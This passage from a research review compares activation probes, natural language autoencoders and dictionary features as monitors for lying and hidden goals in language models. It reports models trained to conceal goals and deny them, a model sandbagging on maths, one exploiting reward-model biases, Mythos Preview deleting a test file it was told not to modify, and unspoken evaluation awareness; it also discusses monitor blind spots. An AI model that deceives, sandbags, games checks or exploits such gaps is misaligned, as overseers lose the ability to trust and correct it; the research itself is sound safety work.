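All their probes read the same six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The simpler probes score each layer separately at the last token and average the scores. The others read the six layers jointly, over all the tokens of the last question and answer. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents have instructions to carry out a hidden side task, the AUROCs for the model Kimi K3 were:

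| Probe | Layers | Tokens | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Scored separately, then averaged | Last | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | Scored separately, then averaged | Last | 0.94 |
| Two joint designs | Read together | Last question and answer | 0.98 |

More than half of the improvement from 0.89 to 0.98 came from making the probe nonlinear, without combining information between layers. The rest could come from combining layers or from reading more tokens. On the other large models, all four probes were within 0.05 of one another. The joint probes were also better at detecting when a hint had made a model give an answer it didn't believe. For falsehoods about topics that are politically sensitive in China, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Reading each layer separately was therefore enough to detect some lies, although the comparison doesn't show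 how well the best single layer would do alone.

The best probes also beat monitors that read only the agent's actions. The highest probe AUROC on SHADE-Arena was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. At a 1% false-positive rate, a joint probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught a larger share of the steps after the side task had begun than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor, by 25 to 28 percentage points. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test data, so the detection rates are probably somewhat too high for both probes and text monitors.

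### Goals that a model denies

The same team looked at eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about its hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. The denials look the same in both cases, so a monitor that sees only the text can't tell which are lies.

A joint probe had an AUROC of 0.90 or more for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that concealed a belief about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues' one-layer probes had a median of 0.75. The joint probe used more layers, but also far more training data and a different scoring method, so we can't attribute the improvement to the extra layers alone. A much simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked if it had told the truth, did about as well, with a median of 0.913 compared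 with 0.908 for the joint probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model themselves, giving it a goal that depended on the customer. If the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, the model steered its answers about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. For free users, it behaved normally. When the model falsely denied this goal to enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the denials, with a false-positive rate of 2%. When it denied the goal to free users, the probe flagged only 2%.

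One reading is that the model's denial to free users was sincere, because nothing in that context made the goal active. The weights still contained the goal, and it would have become active again with the next enterprise customer. Reading more layers of the free-tier conversation might not help. An auditor would do better to read one layer across many different conversations.

Results for a model that deliberately does badly on maths questions in English support the same conclusion. The model mentioned this plan in its reasoning on 94% of new maths questions. But when researchers asked if it had such a goal, the probe could hardly distinguish its false denials from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. The improvement gives some independent support for the explanation that the model hadn't believed it was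 lying, which could otherwise be used to excuse any missed lie.

### Describing one layer in words

A probe looks for a property that researchers have chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary text. It uses two language models, both copied from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h from one layer and one token and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average of

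‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The loss doesn't require the text z to be true or even readable. To make z more likely to be readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text that produced each activation. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

For a rhyme about a carrot and a starving rabbit, the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation at that position. The model then usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", although it completed the line successfully only about half the time. A description of one layer can therefore contain a plan, but the researchers had to change the activation to show that the plan affected the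 ending.

The method can also show that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10 evaluations, it never mentioned a test in its text. The rate of awareness fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

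Two of the 50 control transcripts, which came from Anthropic's internal coding work, were classified as showing a model aware of being evaluated. Both were false positives that arose because the conversations were about designing evaluations, so the model was representing the concept of an evaluation without necessarily believing that it was in one.

Anthropic used the same kind of verbalizer on Mythos Preview. In automated safety tests, the model showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of its turns, mostly without saying so, and another 9.4% were unclear. In ordinary coding work, the rate was about 0.3%. Anthropic also built a simple probe from pairs of prompts that did or didn't mention a test, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. There is no way to know what the model believed, so the disagreement doesn't show which method was wrong.

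Descriptions often contain false details. They may mention a particular king, for example, when the text is about his dynasty but doesn't name him. Broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur at several neighbouring tokens.

Whether monitoring reveals a hidden goal can depend on which layer is examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model biases. An autoencoder for a layer two thirds of the way through produced descriptions that mentioned individual biases but not what connected them.

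### Dictionary features and plain probes

A dictionary feature is a kind of linear probe, because the encoder reads it along one direction. For any property, a probe trained on enough labels can separate the examples at least as well as the feature does, because the feature's direction is among those the training can select. This matches the chess experiment described earlier, in which probes did much better than the best dictionaries.

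A dictionary can suggest properties that nobody thought to label. Anthropic added features to its monitoring list after noticing them in individual transcripts. But a dictionary can lack the feature that matters. While Mythos Preview was deleting a test file that it had instructions not to modify, descriptions at about 10% of the tokens mentioned a grader. Anthropic found features for rule-breaking but none for awareness of a grader, and suspects that its dictionary was too small.

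Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor different tools and asked it to find the cause of the biased model's behaviour. Dictionaries didn't reliably help here either. The dictionary contained a feature for chocolate in recipes but no clear one for reward-model bias. An auditor with the descriptions sometimes found the cause even without access to the training data. The dictionary and the descriptions came from the same layer, so missing information from other layers doesn't explain the dictionary's failure.

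### Using several layers to choose what to watch

Researchers may need several layers only to choose a direction, and could then monitor it at one layer with little compute. The Jacobian lens already works this way, since computing its directions takes all the later layers but reading them takes only one. Researchers can also use the lens once to check what a dictionary feature stands for, as they did with the feature for scientific prose, and then monitor that feature without looking at the later layers.

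Hollinsworth and colleagues' separate probes give this position some support. In their final probes, the training loss was at most 0.51 at every layer, compared with 0.69 for a probe that learned nothing. Information about falsehoods was therefore available at all six layers, so a well-chosen direction at one of them might capture much of it.

The unsafe-code feature shows the limits of this approach. It switched from encouraging an action to preventing it as the feature became stronger, so its average effect would be a poor guide to any one case. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, so researchers would have to recheck their chosen directions on each new version of a model.

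Monitoring one layer instead of several wouldn't save much computation. Even the largest of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model has only about 7 million weights, and it reads activations that the model computes anyway. A text monitor has to run a second large model on the whole transcript. Natural language autoencoders take even more computation. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens. The choice between one layer and several matters more for cross-layer dictionaries, which take a lot of computation to train, and for probes trained on few labels.

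False alarms also limit a monitor's usefulness. Suppose an agent takes a million steps, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so even if it caught every harmful step, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. A probe that uses little compute could still be useful as a first filter, with a more compute-intensive method checking the steps it flags.

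Researchers could test the middle position by training a joint probe on several layers, then fitting a linear probe at one layer to reproduce the joint probe's scores. If the single-layer probe did equally well on kinds of lies that neither probe had seen in training, several layers would have been needed only to choose the direction.

### The shortage of true examples

Any such test needs examples of models that really intend to deceive. Cooney and colleagues note that researchers have no examples of the case that worries them most, a highly capable model that has acquired a harmful goal and lies to protect it. Researchers can instead use models they have trained to lie, but these may only have learned to give certain answers. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One earlier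 model, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed the user was male in 23% of test cases.

For their own models, Cooney and colleagues looked for the hidden belief in the model's written reasoning and kept only the lies where it appeared. But checking that a model believes something is already a form of lie detection, so a test built this way can include only lies that some method can already detect. It also favours monitors that read the reasoning, which is partly why the one in this study had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars, well above the probes.

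The shortage of examples affects the choice between reading one layer and reading several. In Wu and Wei's 32-billion-parameter model, reading every layer helped only after about 9,100 labels, and nobody has that many verified examples of a model's own harmful intentions. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this shortage by training probes on falsehoods that anyone can check against the text. The probes were still improving when the data ran out at about 153,000 examples. It is uncertain how well such probes would work on a model that deceives on its own initiative, because the agents in their tests were told to do the side task. Training a model against a monitor can also change the activations that the monitor reads.
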